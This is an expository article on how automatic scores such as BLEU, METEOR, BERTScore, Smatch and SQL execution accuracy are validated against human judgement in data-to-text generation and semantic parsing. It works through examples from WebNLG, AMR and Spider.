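# Automatic scores and human judgement in data-to-text generation and semantic parsing

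## The two tasks and how an automatic score is validated

Data-to-text generation, a kind of natural language generation (NLG), produces prose that states the content of structured data, such as a table or a set of database facts. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists weather forecasts, sports news and financial reports among the task's applications. Semantic parsing goes the opposite way, from a text to a formal structure that states the text's meaning, which may be a set of facts, a graph or a database query. Researchers usually score both tasks with a program that compares each output with an answer a person prepared. How far to trust such a score depends on how well it agrees with human judgements of the same outputs.

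WebNLG, a dataset and a series of public competitions, covers both tasks. Its facts come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and each is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. In the call for entries to the 2020 competition, Gardent (2020) illustrated both tasks with one example, a set of four triples about the company Trane.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Trane | foundingDate | 1913-01-01 |
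| Trane | foundationPlace | La Crosse, Wisconsin |
| Trane | location | Ireland |
| Trane | numberOfEmployees | 29000 |

The matching English text has two sentences. The first gives the founding date and place in a relative clause ("which was founded on January 1st 1913 in La Crosse, Wisconsin") and the Irish base in the main clause. The second is "It has 29,000 employees." Given the four triples, a generator should write this text or an equivalent one, while a parser should return the four triples when given the text.

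### References, and why an input has many right answers

The human-made answer is the reference. In WebNLG each pair of triples and text serves both tasks, since the text is the reference for a generator and the triples are the reference for a parser. Automatic scores are popular largely because of their low cost. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, cite a count by which up to 60% of language-generation research from 2012 to 2015 relied on them, and note that they are cheaper and faster than human evaluation and that developers need them for tuning. The organisers of the 2020 competition spent about 2,400 dollars on human ratings of the English texts for 178 inputs, a tenth of the test set, according to Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*. A program can score the outputs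 for all 1,779 inputs and repeat this after every change to a system. The organisers ran no human evaluation of the parsers.

A reference records one right answer where there may be hundreds. In *The WebNLG Challenge*, Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017) describe the choices a writer faces even when the content is fixed. Three triples about the astronaut John E Blaha give his birth date, birthplace and occupation. The writer has to decide whether to repeat his name or use a pronoun, which words express each relation ("worked as" or "was"), whether to merge the two facts about his birth, and where to end each sentence. A triple that gives someone's nationality as USA can become a whole clause or the single adjective "American". Five triples can also appear in 120 different orders, before any choice of wording. Test organisers reduce the problem by collecting several references per input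 (2.89 on average for English in 2020, and never more than five), but most correct texts still have no close match.

In the 2017 results, one system, a grammar that linguists had written by hand, tied for third place under BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences of an output also occur in the references and penalises short outputs. It came first under METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word as matches. Gardent and colleagues inferred that the system often expressed the same meaning as the reference writers in different words.

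WebNLG structures are more constrained than prose because their relation names come from a fixed inventory, but one text can still have several defensible parses. The phrase "is based in", for example, could express the relation "location" or "headquarters". Some triples also overlap in content. When Castro Ferreira and colleagues adapted a generator as a baseline, they dropped the triple stating that a person is deceased wherever another triple gave the date of death. A text can also imply facts that its reference structure leaves out. In *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models*, Alberti, Ganchev and colleagues (2022) describe a text that places an astronaut's birth in the city of Zaoyang, in Hubei province. Their parser returned a triple giving Hubei as the birthplace. Human raters agreed that the text implies this, but it counted as an error because the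 reference gave only the city as the birthplace and, separately, the city as part of the province. Similarly, two database queries can return identical results while sharing almost no clauses.

### What people rate

Human judges assess generated text for semantic accuracy, meaning whether it states all of the input data and nothing else, and for the quality of its language. In the 2020 competition, three annotators rated each text on five sliders from 0 to 100. "Data coverage" measured omissions, "relevance" measured additions, and "correctness" measured whether each relation had the right subject and object. "Text structure" covered grammaticality, and "fluency" covered whether the text progressed naturally and was easy to follow.

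A system can score well on one of these qualities and worse on another because different methods fail in different ways. The University of Montréal entered a system that builds sentences from about 200 hand-written templates. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) explains that it copies subjects and objects into the sentence almost verbatim. Such a program is unlikely to omit or invent facts, but its prose is stiff. Its texts averaged 95.2 for coverage, close to the 95.4 for human-written references, but only 77.8 for fluency, against 89.8 for the references. Facebook's entry, a fine-tuned pretrained language model, had the highest average fluency (90.8) but was in the second statistical group for coverage. Across individual English texts, fluency ratings correlated at 0.80 with ratings of text structure but at only 0.49 with coverage.

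A score that tracks one quality closely may therefore be a poor measure of the other, and earlier studies disagree about which quality the common scores track better. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that Stent and colleagues concluded in 2005 that automatic scores suit adequacy (the preservation of meaning) better than fluency, whereas Reiter and Belz found in 2009 that most scores were closer to fluency than to accuracy.

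### Comparing a score with people

To validate a score, researchers collect human ratings of a set of outputs, compute the score for the same outputs, and measure how well the two agree. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) put the ratings in one table and the scores in another, each with a row per system and a column per input. Their WebNLG tables cover 16 systems and 178 inputs.

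System-level correlation averages each row first. Every system ends up with one mean rating and one mean score, and the correlation runs over those 16 pairs. It measures agreement about the order of whole systems. Instance-level correlation keeps the individual outputs, and Gao and colleagues distinguish three ways of computing it:

- pool all 2,848 cells and compute one correlation;
- compare the systems' outputs for each input separately, then average over inputs;
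- compare the outputs of each system separately, then average over systems.

Suppose people and BLEU both give lower scores to texts written for long inputs. The correlation pooled across inputs will then rise, even if BLEU is useless for choosing between two texts written for the same input. That failure shows only when the correlation is computed within each input. When Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic scores by their agreement with people, every change in how they measured agreement altered the ranking, and changes in grouping altered it most.

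Spearman's rank correlation is the most common measure of agreement about order. It replaces each value with its rank and measures how much the two sets of ranks differ. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and values near 0 mean that a high rank in one set doesn't predict a high or low rank in the other. If a score ranks five systems as people do except for one swap of neighbours, Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Kendall's correlation compares the order of each pair of systems. The same swap leaves nine of the ten pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, which gives 0.8. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line, so one extreme system can dominate it.

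How well an automatic score agrees with human judgement can differ between whole systems and single texts. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgement is above 0.9 at the system level but below 0.5 for single segments. Averaging over a whole test set cancels many of the errors made on single sentences. For WebNLG, Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared nine systems on 223 inputs and found moderate to strong correlations for single texts, from 0.49 to 0.73, all statistically significant. At the system level, only the correlation between METEOR and semantic adequacy was significant, but a test on just nine systems will miss a good deal of real agreement.

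Correlation suits ratings on a scale. When annotators sort outputs into categories, such as "omits a fact" and "omits nothing", the raw percentage of agreement misleads, because people who guess will also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. Say that two annotators each find omissions in 10% of texts. If they marked texts at random at that rate, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 91%, which sounds excellent, gives a kappa of 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it allows for any number of annotators, for missing ratings, and for scales on which a near miss should weigh less than a gross one. Both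 statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers use them to check annotators against each other and, where a program assigns categories, to check the program against people.

### Four questions behind one number

People often treat a good correlation with human judgement as answering four separate questions: whether the score separates good outputs from bad ones, whether it correctly ranks systems of very different quality, whether it correctly ranks systems of similar quality, and whether its value means anything on its own. Evidence on one of these questions is weak evidence on the others.

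Instance-level correlation, or a test on outputs with known errors, shows whether a score can separate good outputs from bad ones. Novikova and colleagues judged the automatic scores they studied unreliable for single sentences but still useful for finding cases where a system performs poorly. Very poor texts seem easier to detect than differences in quality between two decent ones.

A score can most easily rank systems that are far apart in quality, so a few bad systems can make it look better than it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined a translation competition with 22 English–German systems. BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across all the systems, but 0.81 without the two outliers. Those outliers accounted for all of the correlation for YiSi-2, a score that compares the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference.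 Without them, its correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

Most published comparisons, however, are between systems of similar quality, because a new method typically improves only a little on the last one. Mathur and colleagues looked at pairs of translation systems whose BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than three points. In more than half of those pairs, human ratings showed no significant difference. In summarisation, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that papers reported an average gain of half a point on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. For systems less than half a point apart, the ranking by ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with the ranking by human judgement. These thresholds need not hold for WebNLG, but on any task, a high correlation across systems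 of widely varying quality does not show that a metric can reliably rank similar ones.

The absolute value of a BLEU score depends on the number of references, how the program splits text into words, and the difficulty of the inputs. One neural system in the 2017 WebNLG competition scored 60.59 out of 100 on subject categories that had occurred in its training data and 10.53 on new ones. The drop probably reflects a real collapse in performance, so comparing the two scores is informative, but neither should be read as a grade. Amazon's entry in 2020 led the English field with a BLEU of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure cannot be the share of its text that was right, because human raters put its texts in the same statistical group as the human-written references on all five criteria.

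Alberti and colleagues (2022) report both BLEU and a structural score on WebNLG. They fine-tuned one copy of T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, to write texts from triples, and another to parse the texts back into triples. They then computed F1 between the input and output triples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output triples that are right) and recall (the share of input triples recovered). Used this way, it needs no reference text.

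Their baseline generator picked the most likely next word at each step. One variant sampled four texts and kept the one whose parse best matched the input. Another kept the parser fixed and adjusted the generator on the test input itself to make the parser more likely to recover the right triples. On the test set, the baseline had a BLEU of 0.54 and a triple F1 of 0.54. Combining the two variants raised triple F1 to 0.65 but left BLEU almost unchanged at 0.53.

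Alberti and colleagues point out that the same parser selected and scored the texts, so the gain might come from texts that happen to suit the parser. They therefore asked people which triples each text expressed, testing the two variants separately and only on examples where the outputs differed from the baseline's. F1 based on these ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.80 for each variant, and the only statistically significant gain was in the recall of the sampling variant. Automatic F1 had also risen, but by a larger amount for the variant that adjusted the generator, from 0.54 to 0.61 over the whole test set.

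The absolute scores are even harder to interpret. The parser's F1 was 0.63 on WebNLG's own parsing test, where people had written the texts, so a score of 0.65 on generated texts cannot mean that a third of the facts were missing or wrong. Alberti and colleagues used BLEU to measure fluency, and it stayed near 0.54 throughout, while human raters scored every version's fluency between 0.98 and 1.00.

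## What BLEU, F1 and their relatives count

### BLEU

To compute BLEU, a program splits the output and the reference into tokens (words and punctuation marks). For each length n from one to four, it lists every run of n neighbouring tokens in the output and computes the share that also occurs in the reference. It clips the counts, so a sequence earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it. An output consisting of "the" four times would get two matches, not four, against a reference with two. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, p₁ to p₄, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

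BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. The four shares are all precisions, which a system could inflate by writing very little. The penalty removes that advantage.

For example, the reference might be "The airport serves the city of Abilene, Texas." One system writes the same sentence with "Austin" in place of "Abilene", which is false. Another writes "Abilene, Texas is served by the airport.", which is correct. If the text is lowercased and punctuation marks count as tokens, the reference and the false output have ten tokens each and the correct output has nine.

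| | False output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens found in the reference | 9/10 | 6/9 |
| Sequences of two | 7/9 | 3/8 |
| Sequences of three | 5/8 | 1/7 |
| Sequences of four | 3/7 | 0/6 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.89 |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 66 | 0 |
| BLEU with smoothing | 70 | 29 |

A wrong name prevents matches only for the sequences that contain it, while a change from active to passive prevents nearly all the longer matches. The correct output scores exactly 0 because a geometric mean is zero if any factor is zero. Smoothing avoids this. The method in the last row adds one to both the matches and the totals for sequences of two to four tokens, which raises the correct output's score to 29, still far below the false one's. Other smoothing methods give different scores, so BLEU scores for single sentences are comparable only if they were computed with the same method.

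Researchers designed BLEU to score whole test sets, so it adds up the matches and totals across all outputs before dividing. For the two outputs above, the pooled shares are 15/19, 10/17, 6/15 and 3/13, and the outputs total 19 tokens against 20 in the references. Pooled BLEU is 43, whereas the mean of the two separate scores is 33. Pooling keeps one sentence without a four-token match from reducing the score to zero, and it gives long outputs more weight than short ones, but familiar wording still scores higher.

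Additional references help more. With several references, a sequence counts if any of them contains it, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output. Suppose a second writer had supplied "The city of Abilene in Texas is served by the airport." All the correct output's single tokens and pairs would then match, along with six of its seven triples and four of its six quadruples. Its BLEU would rise from 0 to 78, while the false output would stay at 66, since neither reference mentions Austin. The correct output would score higher, but only because the second writer happened to use the passive.

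### Looser ways to compare two texts

chrF++ compares sequences of up to six characters as well as single words and word pairs. It averages precision and recall over all these lengths and combines them in an F-score that treats recall as twice as important as precision. Related word forms such as "serves" and "served" therefore earn partial credit, which matters most in languages with many endings. In the airport example, 13 of the correct output's 29 six-character sequences occur in the reference, where BLEU found no four-word match at all. The false output still does better, with 23 of 33.

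METEOR pairs each output word with at most one reference word, accepting identical words, words with the same stem and synonyms. It then combines precision and recall, giving recall much more weight, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of chunks the matched words form. "Served" now pairs with "serves", so the correct output has seven matched tokens in four chunks and scores 0.64 under the original version's weights. The false output has nine matched tokens in two chunks and scores 0.90. It still scores higher than the correct output, but by a much smaller margin than under BLEU.

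BERTScore compares vectors instead of matching words. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. For every output token, the program finds the most similar reference token, and the average of these similarities is the precision. For recall, it finds the most similar output token for every reference token and averages those similarities. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A paraphrase can score well without sharing words with the reference. This tolerance is a weakness with names and numbers, because two Texan cities, for example, appear in similar contexts and are likely to have similar vectors.

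BLEURT is a BERT model trained to reproduce human ratings. It takes the output and the reference together and returns one number, without using a fixed matching rule. *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks* (Vázquez and Torres, 2026) reports that the training data comprised 430,000 rated sentence pairs. In principle, such a model can learn that a wrong city matters more than a passive verb, but whether it has learned this depends on the ratings. Unlike a BLEU score, a BLEURT score can't be worked out by hand.

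All four scores compare the output only with the reference. PARENT, a score for texts written from tables, also uses the input table. A word sequence in the output counts fully towards precision if the reference contains it, and otherwise in proportion to the share of its words that occur in the table. Recall combines how much of the reference the output covers with how much of each table entry it covers. If the table has a single row, "city served: Abilene, Texas", the correct output covers all three tokens of the entry and the false one only two. The correct output's four-token precision also rises from 0 to 0.42, since phrases such as "Abilene, Texas is" consist largely of words from the table. But the false output still has the higher overall precision, at 0.80 against 0.53. PARENT helps most when the reference contains facts that the table lacks, because an output then loses less for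 leaving them out.

### Sets of triples

F1 for triples ignores order and wording, so it avoids most of the problems that paraphrase causes. In the WebNLG text-to-triples task, exact matching requires identical strings. Partial matching gives half credit where two strings overlap, as when a parser returns "Abilene" and the reference has "Abilene, Texas". The scoring program tries different pairings of output and reference triples and keeps the best one.

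Suppose the text is "Trane, a company based in Ireland, has 29,000 employees", and the reference has two triples, which give Trane's location as Ireland and its number of employees as 29000. A parser returns three:

- Trane, numberOfEmployees, 29000
- Trane, headquarters, Ireland
- Trane, type, company

Suppose a parser returns three triples that are all true to the text, but only the first exactly matches one of the two reference triples. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. A second parser returns two triples, one that matches the reference and one that wrongly gives the number of employees as 2900. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so its F1 is higher than that of the first parser, which made no mistake.

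Counting subjects, relations and objects separately reduces the penalty. Five of the first parser's nine elements now match five of the six in the reference, so its F1 rises to 0.67. The second parser produced six elements, five of which match, so its F1 is 0.83. Partial credit compensates for small differences in form, but it can't show that "headquarters" was a reasonable reading or that the reference left out a true fact.

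### Meaning graphs

A triple in WebNLG names its subject and object, but the graphs of Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a widely used notation for the meaning of a sentence, contain nodes with arbitrary labels such as a, b and c. A program must therefore match the nodes of two graphs before comparing them. In *Smatch*, Cai and Knight (2013) proposed the score that *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (2026) calls the de facto standard for AMR. Cai and Knight illustrate it with the graphs of "the boy wants to go" and "the boy wants the football".

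The first step is to write each graph as triples. Some triples give the concept a node stands for, and others give the relation between two nodes. The number in "want-01" identifies one sense of the verb, ARG0 marks the one who wants or goes, and ARG1 marks the thing wanted. The table shows the triples side by side under the best pairing of nodes, which matches a with x, b with y, and c with z.

| "The boy wants to go" | "The boy wants the football" | Match |
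|---|---|---|
| instance(a, want-01) | instance(x, want-01) | yes |
| instance(b, boy) | instance(y, boy) | yes |
| instance(c, go-01) | instance(z, football) | no |
| ARG0(a, b) | ARG0(x, y) | yes |
| ARG1(a, c) | ARG1(x, z) | yes |
| ARG0(c, b) | (none) | no |

Four triples match. If the second graph is the output, precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. The program repeats the count for other one-to-one pairings of nodes, and Smatch is the highest F1 it finds. The best of the other five pairings here reaches 0.36. The ARG1 triples match even though the boy wants different things in the two sentences, because the program has paired "go" with "football" and counts the difference as a mismatch between the concept triples.

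Trying every pairing soon becomes impractical. Two graphs of ten nodes have 3.6 million pairings, and the graphs that Cai and Knight tested had up to 29 nodes. Their usual method starts from one pairing, makes the single swap or move that adds the most matches, and repeats until no change helps. This can stop short of the highest possible score, so the program restarts several times from different pairings. In their tests, one random start reached the best score in 66.5% of cases, while a start that paired nodes with the same concept, plus four random restarts, always reached it. *SemBleu* (2019) reports that published parsing papers used different numbers of restarts, which makes small differences between their scores harder to interpret.

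A more basic problem is that Smatch gives every triple the same weight. If a reference graph has 12 triples, one of which marks the sentence as negative, and a parser reproduces only the other 11, its precision is 11/11 and its recall is 11/12. F1 is then 22/23, or about 0.96, for a graph that means the opposite of the sentence. *Automatic Accuracy Prediction for AMR Parsing* (2019) points out that Smatch can give a missed negation the same weight as a wrong word sense, although the wrong sense may do less harm.

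A parser can score higher for dropping a negation than for the less serious error of picking the wrong sense of one verb. With the wrong verb sense, it returns 12 triples, 11 of them right, and gets about 0.92. A wrong triple lowers both precision and recall, while a missing one lowers only recall. *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of "chapter 7". A parser that attaches the 7 by the wrong relation gets no credit for having the right number, and would have scored higher by leaving the number out.

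Unrelated sentences can have a Smatch score well above zero. *SemBleu* reports a score of 0.25 between the graphs of "The girl asked the boy to leave" and "The woman made two pies". The sentences share no content words, so the overlap must come from role labels such as ARG0 and ARG1, which occur in almost any graph with a verb. Human annotators also score below 1. In Cai and Knight's study, four annotators' graphs scored between 0.74 and 0.92 against the version they later agreed on. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, reports 0.804 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model. This is close to the scores of specialised parsers and within the annotators' range, though the two studies used different sentences.

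Smatch also treats concepts as either identical or different. *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (Zhang, Bouma and Bos, 2024) gives the example of a birdwatcher who is delighted to see a hobby, a small falcon. A parser that was not trained on this sense of the word may choose the pastime. Another might choose "falcon", which is nearly right, but plain Smatch gives neither parser any credit for the concept.

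A variant called S²match gives more credit the more similar two concepts are. Its original version compared word vectors, which doesn't help here because both senses of "hobby" use the same word. Zhang and colleagues instead measure distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. The falcon called a hobby has a similarity of 0.963 to "falcon" and 0.087 to the pastime.

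*SemBleu* applies BLEU's method to chains of linked nodes in the graph and does not need to search for the best pairing. Smatch checks one link at a time, but SemBleu also compares longer chains, so a wrong concept breaks every chain that passes through it. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) used a language model to repair errors of meaning in parsers' graphs and found that SemBleu rose proportionately more than Smatch, which fits this difference in method. The larger rise does not prove that SemBleu is closer to human judgement, because a score that reacts strongly to every changed concept would also penalise harmless changes heavily.

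These weaknesses matter more as parsers improve, because the remaining errors are often structurally small. In *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, Opitz and Frank (2022) examined two parsers whose Smatch scores were on a par with agreement between human annotators, and found frequent errors that badly distorted the meaning.

### Database queries

Queries have an advantage over texts and graphs because a program can run them. Comparing queries in SQL, the usual database language, as strings would fail every equivalent query that is worded differently. Exact-set match, for years the official score of the widely used Spider benchmark, is slightly less strict. It splits both queries into clauses and checks whether the two sets of clauses match, so the order of the clauses doesn't affect the score.

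*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) gives examples of queries that exact-set match misjudges. In one, it rejects a correct query. The reference sorts transcripts by date in descending order and takes the first, while the model's query selects the maximum date. Both return the latest date, but they share few clauses. In another, it accepts a wrong query. The reference selects a teacher's name, while the model's query selects the name from a different table. The official program misses the error because it ignores which table a column comes from, as this often makes no difference.

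Execution accuracy runs both queries and compares the results. Clauses no longer matter, but one database may not be enough to reveal an error. Suppose that a user asks for everyone aged 34 or over:

- reference: `SELECT NAME FROM People WHERE AGE >= 34`
- output: `SELECT NAME FROM People WHERE AGE > 34`

The output is wrong, but it passes on any database where nobody is exactly 34. If everyone in the database is over 34, an output with no age condition would also pass.

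No program can decide in general whether two SQL queries return the same result on every possible database. Zhong and colleagues approximate this check by running the queries on a suite of databases chosen to expose likely errors. They make small changes to the reference query, such as replacing ">=" with ">", 34 with 33, or one column with another, or deleting a condition. This produced an average of 94 altered queries per reference in Spider's development set. They then generate random databases that obey the rules of the original tables, mixing in values from the reference query and values close to them. They keep a database only if the reference returns a different result on it from an altered query that no database already in the suite had distinguished from the reference. A model's query passes if it returns the same result as the reference on every database in the suite.

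From 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, this procedure kept an average of 42 per question. Together the random databases distinguished more than 99% of the altered queries from the references, compared with 95% for Spider's original databases. Many of the rest were equivalent to the reference. Running the reference queries on all the suites took 75 minutes on one processor instead of just over one minute, which is still quick compared with human review.

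Zhong and colleagues then applied the suites to the queries of 21 systems. They inspected 100 queries that had failed exact-set match but passed the suite, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference. Judged against the suites, a corrected version of exact-set match had a false-failure rate of 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Execution on the original database alone had a false-pass rate of 6.5% on average and 9.0% at worst. Both errors were generally more common on harder questions, where they could also change the ranking of systems. The 100 inspected cases are good evidence that the suites do not often pass wrong queries. However, the systems dated from 2020 or earlier, and Zhong and colleagues recommend repeating the check once researchers start to optimise for the new score.

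A test suite can still pass a wrong query or fail a correct one. One altered query selected dogs no older than the average, while the reference selected dogs younger than the average. Their results differ only if some dog's age exactly equals the average, and no random database contained such a dog, so the wrong query would pass. To show how a correct query could fail, Zhong and colleagues imagine a table of basketball results with a column for whether team A won. A query that instead checks whether A scored more points is right for every real game, but it fails if a random database contains games that A won with fewer points.

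Adding more databases also cannot make up for a reference that records only one reading of an ambiguous question. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a request for library customers who borrowed books of exactly three genres on Labor Day in 2023. The database has two columns for genre, and Labor Day fell on 4 September in the United States but on 1 May in China. A query based on another sensible reading would return different customers and count as wrong. Zhong and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a system asked for the oldest person might list names and ages with the oldest at the top. This would satisfy a user, but it does not match the single name that the reference returns.

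### Good dialogue outputs with a BLEU near zero

Vázquez and Torres fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, to write single turns of dialogue. Each input names a purpose, such as greeting or informing, and usually some facts. They then looked for the output sentences on which BLEU disagreed most with BLEURT and with LaBSE, a score that turns each sentence into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. Because they deliberately chose extreme cases, the examples show what can happen but not how often.

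One input called for an open question about cooking fish. The model wrote "Do you like to cook fish?" and the only reference was "What's your favourite fish to cook?" BLEU was 0.07 even with smoothing, while BLEURT was 0.71 and LaBSE 0.83. The two questions share four tokens but only one adjacent pair, "to cook". Vázquez and Torres judged the output perfectly acceptable. A stricter reader might object that a yes-or-no question is not open, but that is not why BLEU was low.

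Another input asked for a greeting, and the model wrote "Hello!" Its BLEU score was 0.05, even though "Hello." was among the 25 references. Two tokens are too few to form a sequence of three or four, and the only pair includes an exclamation mark that this reference lacks. The researchers lowered the score further by comparing each output with every reference separately and averaging the results, whereas standard BLEU accepts a match with any reference. Under averaging, a greeting that closely resembles one reference loses credit for differing from the other 24, so additional references can lower a good output's score here, although they helped the passive sentence about Abilene.

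The third example describes the video game Crysis: "Crysis is an action-adventure shooter released in 2007. It has received good reviews." It opens with the same five words as one of its three references but has a BLEU of only 0.06. Vázquez and Torres count it as a good output. It omits the age rating and the multiplayer mode, so a low score for coverage would be fair, but the question about fish left out nothing and has a BLEU about as low.

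The metrics that tolerate paraphrase also produced odd results. "Sure." is a natural way to agree, but it scored 0.09 on BLEURT and 0.56 on LaBSE against 91 references that included "Of course" and "Absolutely". In a description of another game, Tony Hawk's Pro Skater 3, the model gave the correct age rating, "t (for teen)", then added that the game "is rated t (for physical)". This description scored 0.92 on LaBSE, 0.61 on BLEURT and 0.34 on BLEU. The BLEU score was almost five times that of the question about fish.

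## Controlled tests with known answers

A correlation with human ratings depends on the quality of the ratings, the choice of systems and the way outputs are grouped. Some experiments avoid these problems by using comparisons whose right answer is known in advance. For example, if a researcher replaces a name in a correct sentence with a wrong one, the automatic score should fall. If it doesn't, the scoring method has a fault that noisy ratings can't explain. Passing such a test is weaker evidence about the method, because the comparison is usually much easier than choosing between two good systems.

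### Human texts scored as system outputs

Where a dataset has several references per input, researchers can treat one of them as a system's output and score it against the others. Jagfeld, Jenne and Vu (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Data-to-Text Natural Language Generation*, did this for WebNLG and for E2E, whose texts describe restaurants from three to eight attributes, such as price range and customer rating. They compared the human texts with the outputs of small neural networks that generated text either word by word or character by character. BLEU rises with more references, so they also dropped one reference per input when scoring the networks. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, ran the same kind of test on image captions, video captions and translations by Google Translate.

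| Texts | BLEU of human texts | BLEU of system outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 55.5 | 68.2 (words), 65.8 (characters) |
| WebNLG | 48.3 | 40.6 (words), 43.7 (characters) |
| Chinese–English translations | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| English image captions | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| English video captions | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Chinese video captions | 17.3 | 25.3 |

People scored higher than systems only on WebNLG. Even there, the difference disappeared under ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. METEOR scores were slightly higher for people on the translations and the English video captions, but not on the other two sets of captions.

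One of the researchers checked 90 outputs from the best restaurant network of each type and found that 40% of the word-based outputs and 30% of the character-based ones left out information. Only 49% of the word-based outputs and 61% of the character-based ones had no errors. Nobody checked the human texts in the same way, and Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021) note in *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* that the E2E references often omit facts too. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the human descriptions were more accurate, but the networks' errors make it hard to interpret their lead of more than ten BLEU points as a sign that they wrote better than humans.

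Typical wording probably explains much of the lead. Suppose that 60% of writers mention the price before the location and 40% do the reverse. A system that always uses the common order will match a randomly chosen reference 60% of the time, but a randomly chosen writer will match it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Over four independent choices, the system will match the reference on all four 13% of the time and the writer 7%. The restaurant texts fit this account. On average, one set of human descriptions contained 866 different sentences and 420 different words, compared with 204 and 64 for the word-based networks. WebNLG has more varied inputs and less training data, and the networks made more content errors there, which may be why typical wording was not enough.

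In the same study, Jagfeld and colleagues also found evidence in BLEU's favour. They trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points. On WebNLG, the best and worst word-based copies were more than ten BLEU points apart. A manual comparison on 75 inputs supported the gap, because the worst copy's texts often contained invented facts and ungrammatical sentences. On the restaurant data, the worst character-based copy made many mistakes with short inputs, but on inputs with six or more attributes its texts were occasionally better than those of the best copy, which often left something out. BLEU seemed to penalise additions more heavily than omissions.

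As an extreme case of typical wording, Caglayan and colleagues used one sentence as the output for an entire test set. On short videos with up to 41 captions each, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for a strong captioning system. This is a worst case, because they had searched the training captions for the sentence with the highest BLEU on the test set. On image captions, the best such sentence scored only 9.1, compared with 34.4 for a captioning system. A single repeated sentence would probably score badly in data-to-text generation, where almost every input has its own names and numbers.

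### Deliberate damage to texts

Damaging a text in a controlled way shows which errors affect a score. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates for such changes and tested 25 scores on six tasks. For data-to-text generation, they altered WebNLG references. Some templates introduce false content by changing a name, a number or a profession ("a German musician" becomes "a German architect"). Others drop or repeat a phrase, or harm only the language by jumbling words or adding spelling mistakes. A few make harmless changes, such as writing "two" for "2", which should not change the score.

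Fifteen computer science graduates then gave each template a penalty from 0 to 10 for how much it alters the meaning of a sentence. The direction of the right verdict was thus known in advance, but its size still came from people. With all values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the test statistic is

deviation = (h′ − h) − (f′ − f)

where h and h′ are the human scores before and after the change, and f and f′ are the automatic scores. If people deduct 0.8 for a changed name and the automatic score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the deviation is −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75. A deviation of 0 means that people and the score react equally strongly.

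On the data-to-text examples, most scores changed far too little when random text was added or names were missing, although names often carry the most important information. No score did well on every template. BLEURT was accurate on jumbled words and BERTScore was not, but BERTScore did better on numbers written out as words. In translation, both scores fell too little when a negation was added or a name or number was changed. Both were among the scores that correlated best with human ratings across the tasks, so a relatively good correlation did not guarantee sensitivity to simple factual errors.

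A score with a large deviation can still rank sentences correctly, though. A score that drops by 0.05 whenever a name is wrong will always rank the correct sentence above the altered one, even though its deviation is −0.75. For comparing systems, it matters more whether an error lowers the score more than a harmless change of wording does. In the airport example, BLEU drops when the city is wrong, but it drops much further for the correct passive sentence. A test that changes only one detail of a sentence can't reveal this problem.

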